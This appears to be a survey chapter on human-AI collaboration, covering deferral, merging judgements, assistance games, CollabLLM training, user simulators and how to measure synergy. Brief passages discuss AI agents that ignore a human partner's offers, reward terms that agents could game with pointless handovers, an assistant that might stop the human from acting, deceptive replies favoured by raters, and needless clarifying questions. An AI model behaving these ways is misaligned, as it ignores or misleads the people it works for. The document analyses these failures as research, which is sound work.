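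Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, identify a condition that excludes such cases. Whenever the two parties' combined information allows a better prediction than a constant guess, at least one party must be able to do slightly better than that guess with its own information. The coins fail this condition because seeing only one coin doesn't help predict whether they match. If the condition holds and both parties learn well from their own information and each other's replies, their average error over many cases becomes as low as that of the best predictor in a chosen class with access to all the information. The condition holds, for example, for predictors that add up weighted features within fixed limits.

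The same work shows why the parties need to interact. Collina, Gupta and colleagues construct a case in which no rule for merging the two parties' separate predictions can match the best joint predictor, even though the best predictor for each party, and for both together, is a simple weighted sum. A conversation can avoid the limits of the no-free-lunch theorem because the theorem applies to rules that only process fixed predictions.

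These are theorems, and the closest experiment in this line of work used pairs of AI agents instead of people. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave two language-model agents different halves of a maze's map and had them take turns communicating about the next move. They tested four OpenAI models on 30 mazes, with ten runs of each. Agents that stated a probability for every possible move did no better, or only slightly better, than agents that just named a move. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities before passing them on. After four rounds, this correction at least doubled the success rate.

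Part of the improvement arose because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Replacing predictions of "up" or "left" worked about as well as the correction program for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5. Sending more information did not help. In the two models tested, agents that received their partner's full response almost never solved a maze, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of them when it had the whole map.

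Shi, Hussing and colleagues also show why exchanging actions can fail even with perfect reasoners. In one of their examples, the first speaker's evidence is stronger than the second speaker's next clue. The second speaker therefore recommends the same action whatever the clue is, so the recommendation reveals nothing about it. A stated probability would have changed visibly with the clue. Parties who exchange actions can therefore agree quickly without finding the best action. In a three-round version with particular weights, they end up with the wrong recommendation a quarter of the time, judged against what they would choose if they pooled all their evidence.

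Their analysis covers two likely distortions, overconfidence and a pull towards whatever the previous speaker said. A person who drifts towards the AI's number would have the same effect on the conversation. A designer could correct for this in a similar way, but would need many past conversations with known outcomes. People may also change their habits once they notice that the system adjusts their answers. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) instead lets users set rules for how the collaboration should behave and enforces them over a series of conversations, with statistical guarantees.

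### One party proposes and the other checks

In many systems, an AI drafts a report or recommends a decision and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. The arrangement works well when checking is much easier than producing. Drawing up a hospital rota can take hours, but a manager can see in minutes that it puts one nurse on two wards at once. The manager depends on the AI for the draft, and the quality of the result depends on the manager if she finds mistakes that the AI could not.

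The check fails when mistakes look right. The manager may notice the double booking but miss that the AI has left a newly hired nurse off the list, because people reviewing a draft focus on what it contains. The check can also become a formality that leaves the AI's accuracy unchanged, as happened with the compulsory signature in the pharmacy.

How much fact-checkers rely on an AI assistant can depend on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues gave human fact-checkers an assistant that improved their accuracy. The fact-checkers relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, confidence and explanation, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. A likely reason is that they can copy a verdict instead of reaching their own from the evidence.

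Other experiments fit this result. In one, described in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026), explanations made people accept more AI recommendations without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. In another, interfaces that made people think harder reduced over-reliance but required more effort. However, withholding the AI's verdict could be a mistake where people already reject too much good advice, as the nephrologists did.

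The roles can also be reversed, so that the person proposes and the AI checks. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) considers sets of possible outcomes, such as a doctor's list of possible diagnoses. The AI revises the list, aiming to add correct diagnoses that the doctor missed without removing a correct one that she had included. The paper calls such a removal "counterfactual harm". It sets these aims instead of the more ambitious one of synergy in accuracy because it is still unclear how to guarantee synergy. A longer list is more likely to contain the correct diagnosis, but someone still has to choose from it.

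### A screening trial that combined several arrangements

Hospitals can combine arrangements, using AI both to help allocate radiologists and to propose findings for them to check. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a breast cancer screening workflow in which an AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is the usual practice in many European programmes.

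The first analysis, by Lång and colleagues (2023), covered about 80,000 women randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings with AI support (46,345 compared with 83,231), and the cancer detection rate was similar. A follow-up by Gommers and colleagues (2026) looked at interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. The AI-supported workflow met the trial's preset standard for being no worse on this measure. It also detected about 81% of cancers at screening, compared with about 74% without AI, and did not raise the rate of false alarms.

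This is strong evidence that a hospital can replace double reading with the AI-supported workflow and save a great deal of work. It does not establish synergy, because, as Heydari points out, the trial compared two workflows and had no AI-alone group. A hospital deciding only whether to switch does not need an AI-alone group.

### Choices that are easy to overlook

The arrangements above mostly settle who does what and when. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, argue that designers concentrate too much on matters such as explanations and trust, and set out a wider design space with six elements:

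- the sociotechnical context, including the goal, the time available and who is affected
- assumptions about how people make decisions
- the people who take part
- the AI's capabilities
- the interaction between people and AI
- evaluation of the whole system, beyond accuracy

The list raises questions about the deferral example that the formula leaves out. One is whether anyone is there to read an urgent image that the AI defers at three in the morning. Another is whether the 80% accuracy figure for implants still holds under deferral, since it may come from a rested radiologist with a normal mix of images, and deferral gives her only difficult ones. The formula also requires everyone to agree on how serious an error is, and Turchi and colleagues warn that people often disagree about this when a decision affects several groups.

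Another neglected choice is who has control. In the simplest form of deferral, only the AI can hand over a case. The hospital could also let the radiologist take back any case, which would help when she knows something about a patient that the system doesn't. Turchi and colleagues suggest that initiative can shift between the parties as the situation changes. They also recommend recording who contributed what, so that people can trace and defend a decision later. This is easy in a deferral system, because one party decides each case, but it may be impossible to tell whose judgement prevailed after ten rounds of exchanged estimates.

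The six elements came from workshops and a reading of the literature, and Turchi and colleagues report no test of whether designers who use them build better systems. The elements are also unranked, so a designer has to work out which ones matter for a particular task. The list is most useful for raising questions before a pilot, while the answers can still change the design.

### Which arrangements researchers have studied

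Research on human-AI teams covers these arrangements very unevenly. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 54 experiments from 53 papers by how team members depended on each other, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led, and how they communicated. It found five main types of team.

In the largest type, with 18 studies, an AI assisted one person who made the final decision, usually with one proposing and the other checking. Another 11 studies had three or more members with different roles working closely together, such as a pilot, a photographer and an AI navigator on a reconnaissance flight. In six studies, a person and an AI with different roles had to go back and forth because neither could finish the task alone. The two smallest types had members with interchangeable roles, in pairs (four studies) or larger groups (three). A typical example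 is a person and an AI scoring goals together in a video game.

None of the 54 studies had pooled interdependence, so none merged independent judgements the way Zöller and colleagues did. This is partly because the search covered only papers up to April 2025 with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and researchers who merge judgements tend not to call the result a team. A designer who reads only the teaming literature could miss one of the more promising arrangements.

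The experiments were also small in scale. In 34 papers one person worked with one AI, and none of the 54 studies combined several people with several AI systems. Games were the most common kind of task. One researcher did the coding, and adapting categories from human teams took some interpretation, so the exact counts could change. Hughes and Habli conclude that a finding about one type of team may not apply to another. For example, a result about sharing leadership in a video game is probably of little use for understanding a radiologist who accepts or rejects an AI's recommendation. They ask researchers to report the kind of interdependence, the roles and the pattern of communication in each study.

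No experiment has compared all five arrangements on the same task with the same people and AI, so the following table is based on the reasoning and separate studies above. A designer should use it to choose what to test.

| Arrangement | Dependence it creates | Conditions that favour it | Conditions that count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into parts | Usually sequential: one party needs the other's finished part | The parts separate cleanly and each party is clearly better at some of them | Important details get lost in the handover, or one party is better at everything |
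| Deferral | The AI needs the person for some cases, and the person needs the AI to select them | There are many cases, human time is scarce and visible features show who is better | The person's advantage comes from information the system cannot observe |
| Merging separate judgements | Pooled: neither needs the other to form a judgement | There is a definite answer, errors differ and past cases can be used to choose the rule | Both parties tend to make the same errors, or judging every case twice costs too much |
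| Repeated exchange | Reciprocal: each revises in response to the other | Each party has different information, similar cases recur and outcomes soon become known | The decision is urgent or unique, or the clues are useful only in combination |
| Proposal and checking | Sequential, or reciprocal if the draft goes back for revision | Checking is much easier than producing, and mistakes are visible | Mistakes look right, or the checker tends to copy the proposal |

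## Training AI systems to work with a partner

Most ways of dividing work assume that the AI will respond to what its partner does. Training largely determines whether it will. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, the system may learn to work around its partner. It can still score well, so the problem may go unnoticed.

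### Why a shared reward can teach an AI to work alone

Suppose two cooks work on opposite sides of a long counter, and both earn a reward for every soup the kitchen serves. In an hour they serve 10 soups if one passes onions across the counter and the other picks them up. They serve 6 if each carries onions the long way round. If only one of them uses the counter, the onions lie there and the kitchen serves 3. (The numbers are invented.)

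One of the cooks is an AI in training. If its partner uses the counter with probability p, the AI can expect

soups if it uses the counter = 10p + 3(1 − p)

soups if it works alone = 3p + 6(1 − p)

Using the counter is better only if p is above 0.3. When two untrained systems practise together, they behave almost at random and rarely complete a handover, so p starts low. Each then learns to work alone, which lowers p for the other. They end up serving 6 soups when they could serve 10, and neither can raise the score by changing only its own behaviour.

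In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues call this the "shadowed equilibrium" problem. It arises when cooperation is optional. They call cooperation *required* if the team cannot reach its goal unless every member takes part, which is hard interdependence applied to the whole task. They call it *non-required* if one member could reach the goal alone. In that case, a person can make up for an agent that does nothing, and the team still earns its reward.

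### Counting the help that players use

To detect this, Biswas and colleagues measure how far two players rely on each other's actions. They translate a finished game into STRIPS, a notation for planning problems. For each action, it lists the facts that must be true beforehand, the facts the action makes true and the facts it makes false. An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players, a giver and a receiver, in which

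facts made true by the giver's action ⊆ facts needed by the receiver's later action

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. An interdependence is *constructive* if it meets two further conditions:

- The object involved ends up as part of the goal.
- The object does not loop. The giver never gets it back in the same state, and the receiver has not already held it in that state.

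For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, which makes "onion on counter" true. The other cook can pick up the onion only if that fact is true. If the onion then goes into a soup that the team serves, the handover is constructive. If the second cook puts it back on the counter and the first takes it again, the onion has looped and the handover does not count.

Interdependence Analysis identifies where one party could help another, whereas this measure counts the help that players used. The measure leaves out pooled work, so two cooks who sensibly divide the soups between them and make them separately score zero.

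### Four trained cooks and their human partners

Biswas and colleagues applied the measure to Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve onion soup. They used two kitchen layouts. In one, cooperation is optional because either player can make a soup alone, although passing onions over the counter is more efficient. In the other, cooperation is required because restricted movement prevents either player from making a soup alone.

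The AI players were trained with four methods, FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE. All four are designed for zero-shot cooperation, which means working well with partners the agent has never encountered. Each method first creates a varied population of partners by having agents play with copies of themselves. It then trains a final agent with partners from that population, mainly on task reward. The methods differ mostly in how they vary the partners.

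The researchers recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. These are the averages for games with human partners.

| Method | Reward, optional | Constructive interdependencies, optional | Human attempts ignored, optional | Reward, required | Constructive interdependencies, required | Human attempts ignored, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
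| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in the kitchen that required cooperation and 0.19 in the one where it was optional. The 0.81 is less impressive than it looks, because any agent that serves soup in the first kitchen will appear cooperative. In every row, the reward there is almost exactly five times the number of constructive interdependencies, presumably because each soup takes the same few handovers. The 0.19 is more useful, because it means a developer cannot infer cooperation from a good score when cooperation is optional.

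An attempt counts as ignored when the human does something the agent could build on, such as leaving an onion on the counter, and the agent does not build on it. This probably overstates how often agents ignored real attempts to cooperate. A player may put an onion down just to free a hand, and even in the kitchen that required cooperation, agents ignored more than a third of these "attempts".

A test with a scripted partner removes most of that doubt. The partner put onions on the counter of the optional kitchen for the agent to collect. COLE's agent ignored 89% of these offers, MEP's ignored 76%, and HSP's and FCP's ignored all of them and earned no reward. MEP's agent earned the highest reward, 43, but averaged only 0.83 constructive interdependencies according to the researchers' table (their text gives 1.83). Two players who both followed the strategy would have averaged 6.59. Working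 around a partner can therefore reduce the reward if that partner is relying on the agent to do its share.

Human players saw their partners as more responsive than the measure suggests. When asked whether the agent had responded to their attempts to work with it, they gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 in the optional kitchen, slightly but significantly above the neutral 3. Biswas and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on questionnaires alone. It could also mean that people valued help that the measure leaves out, such as the agent making soup on its own.

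### Rewarding interdependence directly

The obvious remedy is to put the measure into the reward. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues retrained FCP, MEP and HSP with

reward = task reward + 0.3 × reward for constructive interdependence

Over 5 million training steps, constructive interdependence rose steadily with the added term and hardly changed without it, while task scores stayed about the same. With no reported games between the retrained agents and people, it is unclear whether these agents would accept more of a human partner's offers.

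The added term could also reward unnecessary handovers. The rule against loops prevents two agents from passing one onion back and forth, but an agent standing beside the pot could still put each onion on the counter for its partner to drop into the same pot. This handover wastes time, but it counts as constructive because the onion ends up in a soup and never comes back. An agent gains from this whenever the bonus is worth more than the task reward the team loses. The unchanged task scores are not enough to tell whether this happened. They show that the extra handovers did no great harm, but they should have risen if the handovers had saved time.

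The measure can also miss useful handovers. In a rescue example, a nurse gives her medical kit to a teammate to free her hands, then takes it back and treats a victim with it. Because the kit returns to the nurse, the measure does not count the handover. The researchers suggest recording the kit's state as "passed temporarily" in such cases. Someone must then decide in advance which temporary transfers are useful, which is much of what the measure was supposed to determine.

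A handover that helps already raises the task reward, so the bonus is needed only to get agents to discover it. With the two cooks, a bonus worth 5 soups for using the counter together lowers the threshold for p from 0.3 to 0.2. Once both cooks use the counter reliably, the designer can withdraw the bonus, and using the counter remains the better choice. If the handovers then stop, the agents were making them for the bonus. Withdrawing the bonus would therefore be an easy way to guard against interdependence that brings no joint gain.

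### Assistance games

Another approach gives the AI a reason to attend to its partner by making the partner the only one who knows the goal. In an *assistance game*, the human knows the goal, the assistant has to learn it, and both receive the same reward. The idea also goes by the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave it in 2016. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, set out the game in these terms:

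- A human H and an assistant R act in a shared environment, which is in state s at each step.
- The goal is θ. Chance selects it at the start and it then stays fixed. The human can see it and the assistant cannot.
- At each step the human takes action a_H and the assistant takes action a_R. Both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).
- The human chooses on the basis of s and θ, and the assistant on the basis of s and everything that has happened so far.

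Together they try to maximise the expected total reward

J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

where t counts the steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The shared reward is a form of outcome interdependence, and the hidden goal adds task interdependence because the assistant needs information that only the human has.

Training with an assistance game differs from the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare single replies and the model learns to produce replies they prefer. Raters rarely prefer a question to a full answer, and they can be misled into preferring a deceptive reply. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's true goal, regardless of what they believe about the result. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive and gives the assistant a reason to reduce its uncertainty.

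Suppose someone asks an AI to book a restaurant table for Friday without saying whether they want lunch or dinner. The right booking is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth nothing. The AI thinks there is a 70% chance that they want dinner. Booking dinner straight away is worth 7 on average. Asking first costs 1 for the interruption but leads to the right booking, so it is worth 9. More generally, if the likeliest goal has probability p and the answer will settle the matter, the AI should ask when

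value of the right result × (1 − p) > cost of asking

Interrupting the person takes their time, which also lowers the AI's reward because the two share one. If the AI is 95% certain, it should book dinner without asking, since the question would add only 0.5 to the shared reward and the interruption would subtract 1.

### An assistant that learns what to build

Earlier assistance games had at most about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one based on Minecraft with more than 10^400. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house. Placing or removing a block correctly earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

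PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, and the shared reward also varied with the human's actions, so it gave little information about the assistant's own. The safest behaviour the assistant could find was to build almost nothing. The researchers then rewarded it only for its own blocks, but even with a further bonus for correct placement, it built just 7% of the house. They also warn that this reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might gain by preventing the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

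AssistanceZero separates learning the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. The system then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a person removed one misplaced block, the assistant would remove others that were wrong for the same reason.

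The dependence in this game was unequal. The participants could finish the house alone, so they needed the assistant only to save effort. The assistant had a hard dependence on them, but only because the researchers hid the blueprint from it. Even PPO could easily build a house when given the blueprint.

### When the AI has learned the goal

Assistance games may not create lasting interdependence, because the AI needs the human less as it learns the goal. In the restaurant example, it stops asking once it is 90% certain, while it still has more to learn. The goal in the formal game never changes, so each new piece of evidence tends to bring the AI closer to that point. After that, the person may still do part of the work, but the AI no longer needs their knowledge of the goal.

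Real goals change, which restores some of the dependence. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that the person switches from dinner to lunch or back. One week after the person answers, the AI can be 95% sure the answer still holds. This falls to 90.5% after two weeks and about 86% after three, so the AI should ask roughly once every three weeks. This dependence lasts, but it is slight, and an AI that could predict the changes from the person's calendar would ask even less often.

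The AI still depends on people for information about what they want, which is different from needing their skill. One question every three weeks may give people too little influence for this dependence to protect them. The formal game also assumes that the human already knows the goal. Someone writing a personal statement may find out what they want to say only by reading drafts, in which case the AI cannot learn the goal from a single question because the person has not yet decided.

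### Training language models over whole conversations

The same problem of rewarding the wrong thing appears in language models. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that models respond passively to vague requests because training rewards each reply by itself. A clarifying question may be the best next step and still score worse than a confident draft. Their method scores a reply by what happens afterwards:

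reward for a reply = average reward of the whole conversation, over simulated continuations

reward for a conversation = task success − length penalty + interactivity rating

To produce the continuations, another language model plays a user whose goal the assistant cannot see. The length penalty rises with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a limit of 1. A third model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computing needed.

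Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, on document writing, coding and mathematics. Their best version for conversation scored an average of 18.5% higher on task performance and 46.3% higher on interactivity with simulated users than the same model prompted to ask questions. These are relative gains from a low starting point, with accuracy in mathematics rising from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of code tests passed from 11% to 13%.

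In a user study, 201 online workers wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with CollabLLM, the untrained model, or the untrained model prompted to be proactive. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Prompting the model to be proactive made people slower, partly because it asked unnecessary questions. The workers rated their own documents, and nobody wrote without an AI, so the study compares assistants and does not measure augmentation or synergy.

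CollabLLM also asked some needless questions. On questions not used in training, it sought clarification for 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. Training had made the model more likely to ask questions without making it equally good at judging when they were worth asking. One worker also complained of having to repeat information.

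When a reward is given for a whole conversation, it is hard to tell which turn deserves the credit. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive a separate reward for each turn from the final outcome. They report that this made training converge better in mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation.

### Simulated users and real ones

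All these methods need a partner to practise with, and paying people for millions of practice turns would be impractical, so researchers simulate the partner. An assistant may then learn to work well with a simulator that behaves unlike a person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test so far of how much this matters. The researchers trained copies of the same small model with the same kind of reward and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was first trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

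They then asked 283 people to write with two assistants at once, using a procedure based on CollabLLM's user study. At each turn, people saw both replies side by side and chose the better one.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with simulator based on real messages, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
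| Trained with simulator based on real messages, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Practice with the role-playing simulator had no detectable benefit for real users. The assistant's score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, which would have looked like a great success during development. When the researchers paired the same assistant with the simulator based on real messages, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and well organised, whereas people leave things out, change direction and phrase requests confusingly.

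Making the role-play more realistic by giving simulated users varied personalities helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real requests, an assistant trained this way beat the untrained model in 61% of comparisons. The figure was 55% with basic role-play and 68% with the simulator trained on real messages. Using a larger model for the role-play brought no clear gain, but using a larger simulator trained on real messages raised the 68% to 75%. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar pattern in Minecraft. Simulated builders that only maximised their reward predicted human actions poorly and produced the worst assistants, while the best simulators combined planning with imitation of real players.

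The result from Suh and colleagues means that a score with a role-playing user is weak evidence of collaboration with people. This applies to much current work, including *CollabBench* (2026), which trains a language model for cooking and household games with teammates played by another language model. The result does not refute CollabLLM, which did please real users after practice with a role-playing simulator. CollabLLM started from a larger model and used a different reward, and its users rated one assistant instead of choosing between two. Even the 58% does not establish that the writing improved, because it measures which replies users chose, not the quality of the documents they produced.

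More recent training methods try to teach the assistant to predict its user's reactions. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, by Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), the assistant can ask a question, write a draft or submit a final answer. When it writes a draft, it predicts how the user will reply, and if it expects the user to be dissatisfied, it revises the draft before showing it. During training, a simulated user replies to every draft, including the discarded ones, and the assistant learns to predict those replies.

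This raised accuracy on a collaborative mathematics task to 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding the training in prediction also reduced the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. Encouraging the assistant to ask more questions lowered its score in all three kinds of task. All the users were simulated by role-play, so Zeng and colleagues have not yet shown that the gains carry over to people.

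An assistant that corrects predictable faults by itself will need its user less often. This saves the user work, and the user then has to supply only the information that the assistant cannot predict. Zeng and colleagues point out that an assistant without this information should ask for it, since revising on a guess would only make it overconfident.

An AI can also use predictions about its partners to help them exchange useful information. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022) studied records of 29 five-person teams that had to identify a culprit by text chat. Each person had a private clue that the team needed. In a simulation based on the recorded chats, each person had an agent that read the same messages and estimated what every teammate believed. People named the culprit correctly 66% of the time, and the best version of the agents did so 77% of the time.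 When the agents also intervened to spread information, accuracy rose to 79% if they intervened at random and 82% if they used their estimates of what teammates knew. Because the interventions were simulated, no person had to decide whether to listen to them.

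## Testing whether the joint capability is real

A person working with an AI assistant may do no better than either would alone, even if people enjoy using the assistant or it scores well with simulated users. To test this, evaluators need to first choose the outcome measure, then measure the person, the AI and the pair, compare the pair with stronger alternatives, remove contributions to see what changes, and finally report uncertainty and cost. The outcome measure comes first because evaluators who choose it after seeing the results can make almost any pair look good.

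### Fixing the outcome and whose interests count

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to help doctors write discharge letters. Doctors want to finish sooner, patients need the right drug doses, and the hospital pays for the system. A doctor working with the AI can easily improve speed, accuracy or cost while making another of them worse, so the evaluators should write down beforehand what they will measure and who would suffer from a bad letter.

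They should also set a minimum standard, because a pair can have synergy and still be too inaccurate to use. If the doctor alone gets 30% of letters right, the AI alone 35% and the pair 40%, the pair does better than either but still gets most letters wrong.

An average can also hide a group for whom the pair does worse, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out. In a hypothetical case, 900 of 1,000 patients speak the hospital's main language, and the AI is better than the doctor. If the pair beats the AI by 4 points for those 900 but falls 10 points short of it for the rest, overall synergy is still 2.6 points. The evaluators would see the problem only if they had planned to report the groups separately and had included enough patients from each.

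### Testing each party alone

The person, the AI and the pair should work on the same kind of cases, with the same information and comparable time. Evaluators still have many choices within those limits, and those choices can determine the result.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard AI benchmark. Online workers answered some questions alone and others while chatting with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also ran each model alone, 50 times per question with each prompting method.

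In high-school mathematics, people alone got 41% right, and people who used GPT-4o from the start got 70%. GPT-4o alone got 49% when it had to answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, and 85% when it could write out its reasoning. Synergy was therefore +21 points against the single-letter baseline and −15 points against the written-reasoning baseline, although the people, questions and model were the same.

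The AI did not always score higher when it answered in free text. On moral reasoning, GPT-4o alone got 80% with single letters and 72% with free text, while the pair got 79%. Evaluators should test the AI alone in several reasonable ways and compare the pair with the best one, ideally chosen on a separate set of questions. By that standard, people who went straight to the AI beat the better party in only two of the ten combinations of subject and model. Both were with Llama, and the leads were small enough to be due to chance.

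The results also depend on the conditions set for the human. Chang and colleagues stopped participants from pasting the question into the chat, because real users often have a problem in their heads and not in writing. This lowered accuracy. Among conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone always got right, GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36%. In 69%, the person's first message did not closely restate the question, and such messages often left out something essential. A test that allowed pasting would probably show smaller losses, but it would suit only jobs in which the problem is already in writing.

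A test in which people use the AI for the first time and never find out whether their decisions were right may understate what an experienced pair could do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found tentative signs of higher synergy in those that gave participants this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people had the feedback and with negative synergy when they did not.

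### Adding stronger alternatives

A human-AI pair may outperform both the person alone and the AI alone simply because a second opinion of any kind helps. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on generative AI and teamwork, gives better performance and shared expertise as common reasons for putting people in teams. Evaluators should therefore also test two people working together, and the AI alone with as much computing as it used in the pair.

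An example with invented numbers shows why. A tax office has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with known answers. An analyst asks an AI follow-up questions and gets it to reconsider, so the AI gives an average of five replies per question.

| Arrangement | AI replies per question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 0 | 60% |
| AI alone, one reply | 1 | 68% |
| Two analysts together | 0 | 71% |
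| Analyst with AI | 5 | 76% |
| AI alone, majority of five replies | 5 | 80% |

The analyst and AI together have a synergy of 8 points when compared with a single reply from the AI. They also beat two analysts working together, so the AI is a better partner than a second analyst would be. But they score 4 points below the AI working alone with the same computing budget.

The majority of five independent replies is right on about 80% of the 1,000 questions because the AI makes two kinds of error. On 850 questions, it understands the rule but slips in one reply out of five. A single reply is therefore right on about 680 of these, while the majority of five is right on 94%, or about 801. On the other 150 questions, the AI misunderstands the rule and is always wrong.

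Running this AI more times cannot take it above 85%, because repetition removes only the slips. An analyst who recognised a third of the questions it misunderstood could add 5 points above that limit. The pair in the table used its budget badly, perhaps because the analyst was mostly correcting slips. A better design would give her the AI's majority answer and ask her to look for misread rules, but the office would have to test that design too.

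"The same budget" could also mean the same amount of money. An hour of an analyst's time may cost as much as thousands of AI replies, so an equal-cost comparison would favour the AI even more, as long as extra replies kept helping. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o scored 36 points higher in high-school mathematics when it was allowed to write more than one letter.

### Removing or replacing a contribution

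Comparing scores shows whether there is a joint gain. To see where the gain comes from, evaluators can remove one party's contribution or replace it with something simpler.

Removing part of a system can give a different result from replacing it. If the hospital removes the pharmacist who must sign every refill, the work stops. If it replaces her with software that signs automatically, the work continues with the same accuracy. In the tax example, the office could replace the analyst with a script that asks the AI to reconsider four times. If the score stayed at 76%, her questions would have contributed only extra computing. The office could also replace the AI with a blank notepad to test whether the analyst improves simply by writing the problem down.

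Evaluators can also swap in a different partner. In the study by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o alone was on average 25 points more accurate than Llama alone when answering in free text. When people used the models, the difference fell to 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. Someone choosing a model for a team could therefore pay for a large advantage in solo tests and get little of it when people use the model.

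Some tasks are too hard for either party alone, so both baselines are zero and removing either one always stops the work. For these tasks, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) suggests forming teams at random, ideally several times, and rating each member's skill on other tasks. Evaluators can then check whether a team does better than its members' ratings would predict.

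### Reporting uncertainty and cost

If the tax office tests the pair and the AI on separate sets of 1,000 questions, with independent answers, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about ±4 points. The pair's 8-point lead over a single AI reply is clear, but its 4-point shortfall against five replies is borderline. With 100 questions each, the margin would be about ±12 points, and both differences would fall within it. Real margins are usually wider, because one analyst answers many questions and her answers tend to be good or bad together.

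For cost, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proposes the formula

net gain = synergy − λ × cost of the interaction

where λ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the organisation will accept. Suppose the analyst spends five minutes on each question. An 8-point gain is 80 more right answers for about 83 hours of work, or roughly one an hour. If the office sets λ at two right answers an hour, the pair is not worth its cost even against a single reply. Different organisations can reasonably choose different values of λ, so they should publish and justify the one they use.

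### Skill with an AI and skill at the task

The procedure so far treats the person as interchangeable, but some people get far more from an AI than others do. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, measured this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

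When a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. Someone who gets six hard questions right therefore earns a higher ability estimate than someone who gets six easy ones right.

Riedl and Weidmann's model estimates two abilities for each person, θ for working alone and κ for working with an AI, and separates both from the AI's own ability. Suppose that Ana and Ben each have a θ equal to a question's difficulty, so each has a 50% chance alone. With the AI, Ana performs two units above the difficulty and Ben half a unit above it, which gives her an 88% chance and him 62%. A test that they took alone would not have revealed the difference. (This is a simplified version with invented numbers.)

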